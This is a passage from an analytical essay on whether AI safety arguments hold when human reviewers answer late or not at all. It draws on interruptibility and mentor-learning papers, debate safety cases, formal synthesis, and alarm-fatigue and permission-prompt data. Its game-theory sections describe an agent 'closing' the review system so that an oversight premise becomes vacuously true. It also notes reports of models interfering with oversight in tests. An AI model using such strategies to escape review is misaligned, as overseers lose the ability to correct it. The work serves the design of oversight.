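People may also intervene so often that a machine learns the wrong lesson. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside, which is more important. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The robot may learn to stay indoors as a result. Orseau and Armstrong want it to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

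In "Safely Interruptible Agents", an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's behaviour with another policy, such as stopping. A learning method is safely interruptible if its choices still approach the best ones for the original task. The paper proves this for Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state. Sarsa, another standard method, fails because it learns the value of its behaviour with the interruptions included, but a small change fixes this. The result concerns behaviour in the limit, so it is a liveness property.

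The proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, despite the interruptions, so Orseau and Armstrong let the agent ignore some of them. In one version, a press of the button at step *t* takes effect with probability at most 1 − *c*/log *t*, where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. If *c* is 1, the agent ignores about 7% of presses after a million steps and about 5% after a billion. With a smaller *c* it ignores fewer, and an operator whose press is ignored can press again at the next step.

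In a second version, the agent's chance of trying a given action can shrink and still be enough for fairness, as long as it is at least a constant divided by *n* on the *n*th visit to a state. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability, the agent tries the action infinitely often with probability 1. By contrast, the reviewer who answered her *k*th reminder with probability 1/(*k* + 1)² had chances that add up to a finite number. Designers can set the agent's chances in software, but they can't set a reviewer's chances of replying that way.

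The theorem holds even if nobody ever presses the button, since the agent then learns without interruption, so it doesn't depend on people responding. But it also doesn't show that the button prevents harm. That requires an operator who notices the danger and presses the button in time, as Orseau and Armstrong imagine when they introduce the problem.

Their results for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible mistakes. They prove a weaker, averaged result for an idealised agent in a far larger class of environments. They leave open how to handle scheduled interruptions, such as an hour every night at 2 a.m.

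*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents. Its exploration rates keep the agents learning even in the worst case, where the operator tries to interrupt all of them at every step. For the software company, the worst case is instead an operator who never intervenes.

### Mentors who answer every query

Other researchers reduce the need for risky exploration by giving the agent someone to ask. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), an agent receives an input at each step and either chooses an action or queries a mentor, who shows what she would do. Each step's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step, given that none has happened so far, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

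The goal is for the agent to do nearly as well as the mentor in the long run while the share of steps on which it queries her falls to zero. Approaching the mentor's performance is a liveness property because it concerns the limit, whereas avoiding catastrophe is a safety property.

In this model the mentor answers every query before the agent has to act. Suppose instead that she misses one query in ten. Suppose also that her own actions are perfectly safe and that an agent left to guess avoids catastrophe nine times in ten. If the agent makes 100 queries in 10,000 steps, it has to guess about ten times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If it makes 1,000 queries in a million steps, it queries on 0.1% of steps rather than 1%, but it has to guess about 100 times, and its chance falls to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 30,000.

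A late answer doesn't help, because the agent has already taken the risk. An eventual response would be enough only if nothing changed until it arrived, as in a turn-based game or a simulation that the engineers can pause. Otherwise the argument needs a reply within the same step. This assumption is explicit in the model, but anyone who applies the result to a real mentor has to justify it separately.

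*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) uses a mentor because a pessimistic agent is reluctant to explore. At any step, the agent may defer to her, and she then chooses the action on its behalf. It starts with a set of possible models of the mentor, each with a prior probability *w*(π), and updates these probabilities from what she does:

*w*(π | history) ∝ *w*(π) × ∏ π(*a*ₖ | history before step *k*),

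where the product covers the steps *k* on which the agent deferred and *a*ₖ is the action taken on step *k*. A model gains probability if it predicted the mentor's actions well.

This formula needs an action for each deferred step, so the engineers must decide what to record when the mentor is away. If their software times out, does nothing, and records "do nothing" as the action, the agent learns that the mentor recommends doing nothing, particularly in situations that arise at night. Leaving out the unanswered steps avoids this error, but then the agent learns only from situations in which she tends to answer. Her silence therefore delays the agent and can also distort what it learns about her wishes.

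### Reviewers and judges in safety cases

Safety cases are about actual deployments, so their assumptions about people matter more directly. If the sample case in *Safety cases for frontier AI* relied on its staff member to stop flagged misuse, it would have to assume a bounded response, because she would need to act before the misuse succeeded.

Developers combine controls that rest on very different assumptions about the user. OpenAI designed Operator, an agent that used websites on a person's behalf, to ask for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, require active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and decline some high-risk tasks. Confirmation works as an approval gate, supervision needs the user to step in before a mistake does damage, and declining a task requires nothing from the user.

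*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that an AI system doing research inside an AI company will not sabotage it. During training, two AI systems debate the answer to a question and a human judges the result. The developers reward the systems based on that judgment, aiming to make honesty the best strategy. The argument rests on four claims: that training has brought both systems close to their best possible play, that such play is mostly honest, that continued training keeps the error rate low during deployment, and that the remaining errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

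The premise about people, which Buhl and colleagues list among their key assumptions, is that human input is good enough to reward correct answers reliably. This input may be "simulated", for instance by a model that predicts human judgments. A simulated judge can answer as fast as the software runs, so in that case only the quality of the judgments is in doubt.

If people supply the judgments during deployment, their speed matters too. The argument applies to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions do little damage. Buhl and colleagues make this precise with two numbers: ρ limits how much one decision can cost, and *k* is the delay before the system is retrained. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over *T* decisions, compared with an aligned system, can be kept to the order of

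ρ*k*√*T*.

If judges fall behind and the delay grows from 100 decisions to 1,000, this bound becomes ten times as large. If we assume only that they answer eventually, *k* has no maximum and there is no bound. The argument must therefore assume at least that human judges give good judgments within a fixed delay. The definition of low stakes includes the delay, but the list of key assumptions covers only the quality of the input.

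The proposed deployment has other features that reduce its reliance on quick replies. One copy of the system works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, it runs for a fixed period such as 12 hours, it returns something like a research paper, and the data centre is reset. If the developers stop sending questions, the research stops, which is safer than having the system keep working while its reviewer is away.

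Someone still has to check the results. Buhl and colleagues expect a 12-hour run to replace one to two weeks of human work. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, each run needs half to one working day of checking, and two runs a day would occupy one or two reviewers full time. Developers can avoid a backlog by sending fewer questions, but this doesn't help if they use the results before anyone has checked them.

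A second copy of the system answers developers' questions directly and can't run code. The company logs and monitors these conversations, partly to detect attempts at manipulation. This protects people only if someone acts on what the monitoring finds before the manipulation succeeds. The software company also assumed that its reviewer would act, but without this deadline.

The table lists the weakest assumption about people that each argument needs:

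| Argument | Claim | Kind of claim | Weakest assumption about people | Do the authors state it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegrini and colleagues | The agent eventually works out what the user meant | Liveness | The user eventually answers every necessary question, and the questions end | No |
| Xia and colleagues | The agents never deadlock or hold the same lock | Safety | None | They declare weak fairness and note that it has no effect |
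| Chiodo and colleagues | The person and the machine together produce an output | Liveness | She eventually answers every query; preventing harm needs a deadline | Yes, in the stronger form of instant answers |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | The robot leaves its off switch working | Safety, inferred from a result about incentives | She chooses well and answers with probability 1, or above a threshold that depends on the robot's belief | They state that she chooses well, but not that she answers |
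| Orseau and Armstrong | Interruptions don't bias what the agent learns in the long run | Liveness | None about replies; interruptions must leave room for exploration | Yes |
| *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* | The agent avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor | Safety, with a liveness claim about the limit | The mentor answers each query before the agent must act | Yes, as part of the model |
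| *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* | On deferred steps, the agent takes the mentor's action | Safety | The mentor chooses an action within the step | Yes, as part of the model |
| *Safety cases for frontier AI*, if it relied on flags | Misuse doesn't cause a catastrophe | Safety | Staff act on a flag before the misuse succeeds | No |
| Buhl and colleagues, with human judges | The research system causes no unacceptable outcome | Safety | Judgments are good and arrive within a fixed delay | They list quality as a key assumption; the delay appears in the definition of low stakes |

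## Assumptions that the AI system can make false

An AI system can affect whether its overseer responds. Suppose a safety case claims that if the overseer keeps responding (*A*), the system behaves well (*G*). The implication *A* ⇒ *G* is false only when *A* is true and *G* is false, so a system can satisfy it either by behaving well or by causing the overseer to stop responding. In the second case the implication is vacuously true, meaning true only because its premise is false.

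*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win, provided no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by working hard to win, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of systems from specifications. A synthesis tool takes an assumption *A* about the environment and a guarantee *G* for the system, and looks for a strategy that satisfies *A* ⇒ *G* whatever the environment does. A strategy that makes *A* false satisfies this formula just as well as the one the designer intended. In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert examined 79 specifications and found that this problem is common.

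*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with two robots in a maze of six cells. The first robot has to keep visiting two opposite corners, on the assumption that the second keeps visiting the other two. Both have to pass through the middle cells, so they need to make room for each other. But the synthesis tool slugs produced a strategy in which the first robot waits for the second to move up, then parks in the lower left corner forever. The second robot can no longer visit that corner, which makes the assumption false, so the first robot meets its specification without ever going back to its own corners.

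### A game with five states

The same thing can happen with a reviewer. In the following game, the state determines whether the agent or the reviewer moves next:

- In *working*, the agent either files a request, which leads to *request waiting*, or moves to *closed*.
- In *request waiting*, the reviewer either answers, which leads to *answered*, or does something else while the request keeps waiting.
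- In *answered*, the agent either carries out her decision, which leads to *done*, or ignores it and returns to *working*.
- From *done*, the agent returns to *working*.
- In *closed*, nobody can review anything again, and the game stays there forever.

The game doesn't describe how a review system comes to be closed, because the logic is the same in every case. The specification is

GF *answered* ⇒ GF *done*,

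which means that if the reviewer answers infinitely often, the agent carries out her decisions infinitely often. A strategy for the agent wins if this formula holds in every run, whatever the reviewer does.

The cooperative strategy is to file a request whenever possible and carry out every decision. It wins because each answer leads to *done*. The closing strategy is to move to *closed* at once, so the run is *working*, *closed*, *closed* and so on. The reviewer never gets a turn, so she answers nothing, however diligent she is. The premise is therefore false, and the agent wins. The agent can lose only if it receives infinitely many answers and carries out finitely many of them.

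The robot in the off-switch game could also bypass the human, but its uncertainty about her preferences gave it a reason not to. The agent here has only a formula to satisfy, without payoffs or beliefs, and both strategies satisfy it equally well.

Part of the problem disappears if we read the implication more strictly. GR(1), a class of specifications that tools can handle efficiently, combines safety properties with liveness properties of the form GF *p*. Under its usual reading, as Bloem and colleagues explain, the system has to keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. If one guarantee is that no flagged change enters the software without approval, an agent that closes the review system is still bound by it. But GF *done* is a liveness guarantee, so closing the review system is still a winning strategy.

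### Who controls whether a review is possible

The reviewer can't answer infinitely often without the agent's help. Even a harmless agent can make that premise false, simply by never doing anything that needs a review. Strong fairness asks nothing of her in that case. In this game a review is enabled exactly in the state *request waiting*, so the assumption is

GF *request waiting* ⇒ GF *answered*.

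If this is the premise of the specification, the closing strategy no longer wins. No request is ever waiting, so the fairness assumption is vacuously true. The agent must therefore achieve GF *done*, but it doesn't. Only the reviewer can make this premise false, by leaving requests unanswered.

Weak fairness also works in the game as described. In a variant where requests lapse, the game returns to *working* whenever the reviewer does something else, and the agent has to file again. Weak fairness then doesn't guarantee a review, as with the requests that expired every hour, so even the cooperative strategy can't guarantee that the agent reaches *done*. Strong fairness still guarantees a review.

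The table gives the result for each premise, with GF *done* as the guarantee:

| Premise about the reviewer | Does the cooperative strategy win? | Does the closing strategy win? |
|---|---|---|
| She answers infinitely often | yes | yes |
| Weak fairness, and requests keep waiting | yes | no |
| Weak fairness, and requests lapse | no | no |
| Strong fairness | yes | no |

A fairness assumption that the agent can't make false may still not lead to a review. Strong fairness obliges the reviewer to act only if review is enabled infinitely often, and the agent's behaviour determines whether it is. If the agent files ten requests and then closes the review system, review has been enabled only finitely often, so the reviewer can ignore all ten without violating the assumption.

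In the table, a lack of reviews counts against the agent because the guarantee is unconditional. Many natural guarantees aren't. Suppose the company instead requires that the agent eventually carry out every decision:

G(*answered* ⇒ F *done*).

The closing strategy satisfies this formula under any premise or none, because there are no decisions to carry out. "The agent has complied with every review" is true of an agent that nobody has ever reviewed. A safety case that uses a conditional guarantee therefore needs a separate argument that reviews take place.

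### Choosing a premise the agent cannot defeat

One remedy is to restrict which assumptions a specification may contain. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, start from a guarantee that no system can meet and compute an assumption that makes it achievable. They want the assumption to constrain only the environment, and they express this by requiring that the environment be able to satisfy it whatever the system does. For the game, the condition on a premise *A* is

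∃ reviewer's strategy ∀ agent's strategies: the resulting run satisfies *A*.

GF *answered* fails, because the reviewer never gets a turn after the agent has closed the review system, whatever her strategy. Strong fairness passes, because she can satisfy it by answering every request that reaches her. Chatterjee and colleagues compute liveness assumptions of this form. They choose certain moves of the environment and assume that if the environment could make one of these moves infinitely often, it does so infinitely often. In the game, they would need only the move from *request waiting* to *answered*.

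Chatterjee and colleagues also want the assumption to be as weak as possible, and they show why with an example simplified from a hardware design. A circuit has to grant every request eventually, but after a "cancel" signal it must withhold the grant for one step. If the environment sends "cancel" forever, the circuit can never grant anything. Assuming that the environment never sends "cancel" makes the requirements achievable, but a circuit built on that assumption would ignore the signal. An agent designed on the assumption that its overseer never says stop could likewise ignore her if she did. They show that there isn't always a single weakest assumption, and that finding the smallest set of fair moves is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known. They settle for a set from which no move can be dropped.

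D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues (2010), in *Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models*, propose a stricter condition, called compatibility. It requires that from every state, not just the start, the system has no strategy that forces *A* to be false while respecting the safety goals (the game has none). The difference matters if the reviewer can make a mistake. Suppose the agent can move to *closed* only after she has given it permission to change the review system. If she never gives permission and answers every request, GF *answered* holds whatever the agent does, so the assumption now passes the test of Chatterjee and colleagues. But in the states after she has given permission, the agent can make GF *answered* false, so the assumption isn't compatible.

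D’Ippolito and colleagues found the same fault in their running example. A robot arm in a factory has to keep finishing products, on the assumption that raw products keep arriving. To keep the model finite, they returned each finished product to the start as a raw one. The supply of raw products therefore depended on the arm, and an arm that did nothing would have met the specification by making the assumption false. They fixed this by assuming instead that whenever the arm finishes a product, a raw one eventually arrives. The company could likewise replace "the reviewer keeps answering" with "whenever a request is waiting, the reviewer eventually answers it".

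A simple mechanical test for such faults is to replace the guarantee with one that is always false and check whether the agent can still win. If it can, it must be making the assumption false. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, include this check in software that builds controllers for robots and drones. When a specification fails, the software can report a minimal set of assumptions responsible.

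Some premises also become false without the agent doing anything. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, consider a circuit that shares a data line between two devices, on the assumption that nobody ever locks the line. If someone locks it even once, the specification allows the circuit to behave arbitrarily from then on. They point out that the circuit can keep all its original guarantees under the weaker assumption that the line is unlocked infinitely often. Similarly, the premise that a reviewer is always on duty becomes false the first evening she goes home, and a safety argument can avoid this by assuming only that she is on duty infinitely often.

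A deadline used as a premise is fragile in the same way, because one late answer makes it permanently false. The deadline is a safety assumption, so even the strict reading of GR(1) then releases the agent from its safety guarantees. The agent also has some influence over whether the overseer is late, because it determines how many requests she gets, and many requests tire her. The company should therefore leave her speed out of the premises when it states the guarantee that flagged changes need approval, since an approval gate works without any assumption about how fast she answers.

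### Ruling out the closing strategy

The other remedy keeps the premise and restricts the agent's strategy. D'Ippolito and colleagues define two such conditions, which Bloem and colleagues later included in a survey of the field. Both apply to a winning strategy *M* and concern every finite history σ that can occur under *M*.

A strategy *M* is best-effort if, whenever no continuation of σ under *M* satisfies *A*, no other winning strategy allows σ to occur and then continue in a way that satisfies *A*. In other words, if the agent has made the premise impossible, no other winning strategy could have kept it possible from that point.

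A strategy *M* is assumption-preserving if, whenever no continuation of σ under *M* satisfies *A*, no continuation of σ in the whole game satisfies both *A* and the safety goals. This is the more demanding condition because it compares *M* with every possible run of the game, including those in which the agent fails to meet its guarantee.

The closing strategy fails both tests for the premise GF *answered* at the start. This is because no continuation under it contains infinitely many answers, although the cooperative strategy wins and allows them. The cooperative strategy passes both tests because, after any history, the reviewer could answer every request from then on.

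Majumdar and colleagues require a winning strategy to be non-conflicting as well. Write *R* for the set of runs that can occur under the agent's strategy, *A* for the set of runs that satisfy the premise, and pfx for the set of all finite opening parts of a set of runs. The condition is

pfx(*R*) = pfx(*R* ∩ *A*).

This condition requires the premise to be feasible given the system's behavior once the agent's strategy is fixed. The cooperative strategy meets it, but the closing strategy does not.

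The three conditions give different results for an agent that acts partly at random. Suppose that each time the agent is in *working*, it tosses a coin to decide whether to file a request or close the review system, and that it carries out every decision it receives. If the reviewer answers every request, the agent eventually closes the system with probability 1. Yet this strategy meets the written definition of best-effort. Before the agent closes the system, a continuation with infinitely many answers is still possible, because the coin could in principle always favour filing. Afterwards, no strategy could bring the reviews back. The strategy is assumption-preserving for the same reason, even though D’Ippolito and colleagues introduce that condition with the idea that a controller should never prevent the environment from achieving its assumptions. The strategy fails the condition of Majumdar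 and colleagues, because a history that ends in *closed* has no continuation with further answers. Their strategies are deterministic, but their formula applies to any set of runs. Language models usually choose their output partly at random, so safety arguments about them should require this stronger condition.

Their algorithm finds non-conflicting strategies for GR(1) specifications, and its running time grows no faster with game size than the standard method's. In the maze, it produces the strategy in which the robots make way for each other. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, also synthesise systems that do not prevent any assumption from being satisfied, even where they could.

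A non-conflicting strategy keeps a response possible but doesn't make one likely. For example, a strategy that gives the reviewer one brief chance to answer each year is still non-conflicting, because every history has a continuation in which she takes all her later chances. The condition can't be checked from a log, even an infinitely long one, because it concerns what could have happened instead. The same log of a request waiting forever could come from a system in which the reviewer could have answered at any time or from one in which her answer could never have arrived.

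### Trained models

All these methods produce a strategy from an explicit description of the game, so engineers can inspect the result. They need to inspect it because a strategy can satisfy its specification and still be useless. When Conner and colleagues wrote the assumptions about retries in one way, they obtained strategies that entered cycles from which the robot could never reach its goal. Their software therefore searches every finished strategy for such cycles and does not install one that contains them. This is feasible because the strategies are small. The controller for a simulated robot that opens a fridge and a pantry and carries two items to a table has 46 states, which the software reduces to 27.

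Developers instead train a language model by adjusting its parameters until it does well in training, and the result comes with no list of states and no proof that its behaviour is best-effort or non-conflicting. They can test the model on many histories, but the conditions apply to every history that could occur. Training may also reproduce the original fault. If developers score an agent only on how well it complies with the reviews it receives, an agent that receives no reviews gets no penalty. Developers and outside evaluators have reported that some current models interfere with oversight in tests, so developers can't simply assume in a safety case that a trained agent would choose the cooperative strategy.

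The conditions on the premise are more useful here because they cover every strategy the agent might follow. If a premise is compatible with the game, the agent can't force it to be false, whether the agent is a trained model or a synthesised controller. The company can also change the game by removing the agent's ability to move to *closed*. The agent can then only file requests from *working*, so even GF *answered* depends on the reviewer alone. In the real office the agent can also do work that needs no review, so the fairness assumption is still the better premise.

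Such a check covers only the moves that the engineers put in the model. If the agent can affect the review system in a way they overlooked, it may be able to make an assumption false even though the assumption passes the check. Bloem and colleagues advise scepticism about assumptions on anything physical and on human operators. A model of human operators is also likely to be incomplete. One approach in their survey hands control to a human operator, with advance warning, when the environment threatens to make the guarantees impossible. This avoids relying on the environment, but the operator must take over before the warning time runs out.

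The agent's control over whether a review is ever enabled also depends on who files the requests. In the game, the agent files them, so it has this control. In the software company, the monitor flags changes, so the agent has this control only to the extent that it can influence the monitor or the queue. If the company keeps both out of the agent's reach, it can compare the number of flags the monitor raises with the number of requests that reach the reviewer. A gap would show that she never had a chance to answer some requests, which her record of answered requests could not reveal.

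## How often and how quickly people respond

Suppose the software company has made sure that its agent can't interfere with reviews. Whether a flag gets an answer then depends on the people who receive it, whose reliability engineers can express as a probability. The mathematics gives the conditions under which an answer is certain to come. The best evidence on whether real people meet those conditions comes from hospital nurses and users of coding agents.

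### The chance that nobody ever answers

Suppose the ticketing system keeps alerting the reviewer to one request, and alert *k* draws a response with probability *p*ₖ, independently of the other alerts. The chance that she never responds is

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

This product is zero exactly when the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … is infinite or some *p*ₖ equals 1.

An infinite sum is enough because 1 − *p* is never more than e⁻ᵖ. The chance that she ignores the first *n* alerts is therefore at most e raised to the power −(*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ), which tends to zero as the sum grows. If the sum is finite and no *p*ₖ equals 1, there is a positive chance that she never responds. This is because the probabilities from some alert onwards add up to less than 1/2, so she has a better than even chance of ignoring all of those alerts, and she also has some chance of ignoring the finitely many earlier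 ones.

The table compares three reviewers:

| Chance that alert *k* draws a response | No response after 5 alerts | After 20 | After 100 | Ever | Average number of alerts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 every time | 59% | 12% | 0.003% | 0% | 10 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 30% | 29% | 29% | 29% | infinite |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 17% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0% | infinite |

If the chance of a response halves with each alert, almost all responses come within the first five alerts, and about 29% of requests go unanswered however many alerts the system sends.

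If the chance that she responds to the *k*th alert is 1/(*k* + 1), the chance that she ignores the first *n* alerts is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × *n*/(*n* + 1), which equals 1/(*n* + 1). This tends to zero, so she eventually responds with probability 1. But the average number of alerts needed is the sum of these chances over *n* = 0, 1, 2, …, which is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … and is infinite. With one alert a day, half the requests get a response on the first day, but one in 366 still has none after a year. For the first 33 alerts, she is more likely to have responded than the reviewer who responds to a tenth of alerts, so someone comparing them from a short log would choose the wrong one.

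The formula also assumes that responses are independent, which is doubtful for people. Suppose the company sells its agent to many customers and finds that 10% of first alerts get a response. It may be that every reviewer responds to one alert in ten, so every request eventually gets a response. Or one reviewer in ten may respond to every alert while the other nine have left, so 90% of requests never get a response. The company can distinguish these cases by checking second alerts about requests that went unanswered the first time, because 10% of them would get a response in the first case and none would in the second.

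### Fatigue and the number of states

Assuming strong fairness for separate steps lets one prove the same liveness properties as assuming that every step has an unknown positive probability. According to the survey by van Glabbeek and Höfner, either assumption guarantees an outcome exactly when the system can reach that outcome from every state it can get into, and every infinite run that avoids the outcome contains a loop. In a system with finitely many states, every infinite run repeats a state, so only the first condition matters.

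If we treat the reviewer's reply as one of the system's own steps, the four-state drawing meets both conditions once a request is waiting. She can answer at any point in that state, and the run in which she never answers loops on *request waiting*.

Growing fatigue, by contrast, requires a separate waiting state for each number of ignored alerts, and so infinitely many states. A run in which she never answers passes through each state only once. Each answering step is therefore possible only once, and strong fairness for separate steps never requires her to take any of them. The survey's result no longer guarantees an answer, because it applies only when an answer is certain for every choice of positive probabilities. If her chances of answering successive alerts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, she may never answer.

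The company could still define "she answers request 17" as a single task. Strong fairness for that task requires her to answer no matter how tired she is, but probability no longer supports the assumption.

Rest doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Van Glabbeek and Höfner describe a program in which fairness forces a number *y* to go down occasionally, but *y* may still drift upwards forever. Only full fairness, which assumes that an outcome will happen if it always stays reachable, guarantees that this program ends. If *y* is the reviewer's fatigue, an occasional day off lowers it but may not stop it from rising over time.

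The overseer is certain to respond eventually if her fatigue levels off with her chance of responding still above zero. If that chance never falls below 1%, for example, the probability that she ignores *n* alerts in a row is at most 0.99ⁿ, which tends to zero. Any model with finitely many levels of fatigue, and a positive chance of response at each, has such a minimum. Measurements can show that her chance of responding declines over the period they cover, but they can't show that the decline stops afterwards.

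### Alarms in hospitals

Hospital researchers were timing responses to alarms well before coding agents existed. A bedside monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rate, oxygen level or another measurement leaves a set range. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* quotes the international standard for such alarms, which counts an alarm as actionable if staff should intervene within a time window that depends on its priority. The paper describes alarm fatigue as staff becoming desensitised, which is associated with a "delayed, inadequate, inappropriate, or absent" response.

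Only an absent response breaks the assumption that someone eventually responds, so a safety case needs separate figures for absent, late and careless responses.

In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) measured how long nurses at a children's hospital took to respond after an alarm sounded at the bedside. Only 12.9% of the 1,014 alarms they classified in intensive care were actionable, and only 1.0% of the 1,431 on an ordinary ward. Nurses took longer to respond when they had recently been exposed to more alarms that needed no action.

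That pattern fits psychology experiments the paper cites, in which people quickly learned to ignore frequent false alarms or respond to them more slowly. But the hospital study was observational. A nurse whose patient sets off many alarms may also have more work at the bedside, which could slow her down even if she is just as attentive.

About 76% of the intensive-care alarms were valid, meaning that the patient's measurements really had changed, but most of those changes required no action from the nurse. More accurate monitors would therefore not have removed most of the alarms. Likewise, even if the software company's monitor flagged only genuine anomalies, its reviewer could still learn that flags rarely need action.

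A later study from the same group found longer delays, with a mean response time of over ten minutes, and fewer than 1% of alarms were actionable, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), a summary on a US patient-safety site. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) lists some factors that affected response times: how long the nurse had been working, how many patients she had, her physical and mental fatigue, and the severity of the patient's condition.

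The effect of severity makes the ten-minute mean harder to interpret. If nurses can often tell which alarms matter, they may respond quickly to dangerous ones and slowly to harmless ones, and the mean then mostly describes the harmless ones. The company's reviewer may have less information, since she may know nothing about a flagged change until she opens it. If harmful and harmless changes look the same until then, she will take equally long to get to both.

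Alarms can also stop before anyone arrives. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. A nurse who took ten minutes to respond would arrive after most of them had stopped. As with requests that expire, weak fairness then requires nothing of her. If the alarms keep recurring, strong fairness requires her to catch one eventually, but not necessarily the one that matters.

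People can receive too many requests or alarms to respond promptly. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, or roughly one every 105 seconds.

Training seems to help somewhat. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive-care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9% afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting the patient's signs, and either dealing with the cause or telling a doctor. Silencing an alarm, responding late, or ignoring it counted as ineffective. The study groups all ineffective responses together, so its figures don't show how many alarms got no response and how many got a late or careless one.

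### Approving without looking

Permission prompts for coding agents give clearer evidence about attention, because a prompt holds the action until the user answers. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. It also described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the acceptance rate at 97%.

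A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so the same people may read a plan closely and then approve the commands that carry it out without paying much attention.

To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

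Testers caught 6 commands that the classifier allowed. If the testers and the classifier had both checked every command, they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so a human check after the automated one would have added very little.

Anthropic published these results to support making the classifier the default instead of manual approval. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, and people may look harder at commands that could damage their own projects. Anthropic had written in an earlier engineering post that automatic checking was "arguably a regression" for somebody who reviews every action carefully. The experiment suggests that such people are rare, at least among paid testers.

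Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This looks like a falling *p*ₖ, where a "response" here means refusing a dangerous command. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. The two percentages are also consistent with either a floor of 5% or a continued decline towards zero.

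Even a guaranteed minimum chance of refusal would not make the prompts safe. Suppose a user is asked to approve 20 dangerous commands and has an independent 5% chance of refusing each. She has a 64% chance of refusing at least one, and given enough commands she is certain to refuse one eventually. But every command she approves runs immediately, so she is protected only if she refuses them all. With just two commands, the chance of that is already only one in 400.

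Many users skip some or all of the permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands in advance. About 62% had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. When no prompt appears, approval is never enabled, so even strong fairness does not require the user to respond.

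### Watching and interrupting

Users who stop approving individual actions may still watch the agent and step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they oversee the agent and haven't necessarily stopped overseeing it.

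These numbers can also be read less favourably. A user who is asked to approve each action can reject a bad one at the prompt, but a user who has turned off the prompts can only interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions replace rejections. Many interruptions had nothing to do with danger. About 32% supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who stop after ten.

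A user can interrupt a turn only before it ends. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so in half of all turns she had less time than that to notice a problem and react. By early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes. She has plenty of time to interrupt a turn that long, but she may be doing something else.

Anthropic also examined tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending an email, made through its public interface for developers. Some form of human involvement was apparent in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% of calls on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. A model inferred human involvement from the context of each call, so the percentages show how often a person was probably present, but not whether that person was paying attention.

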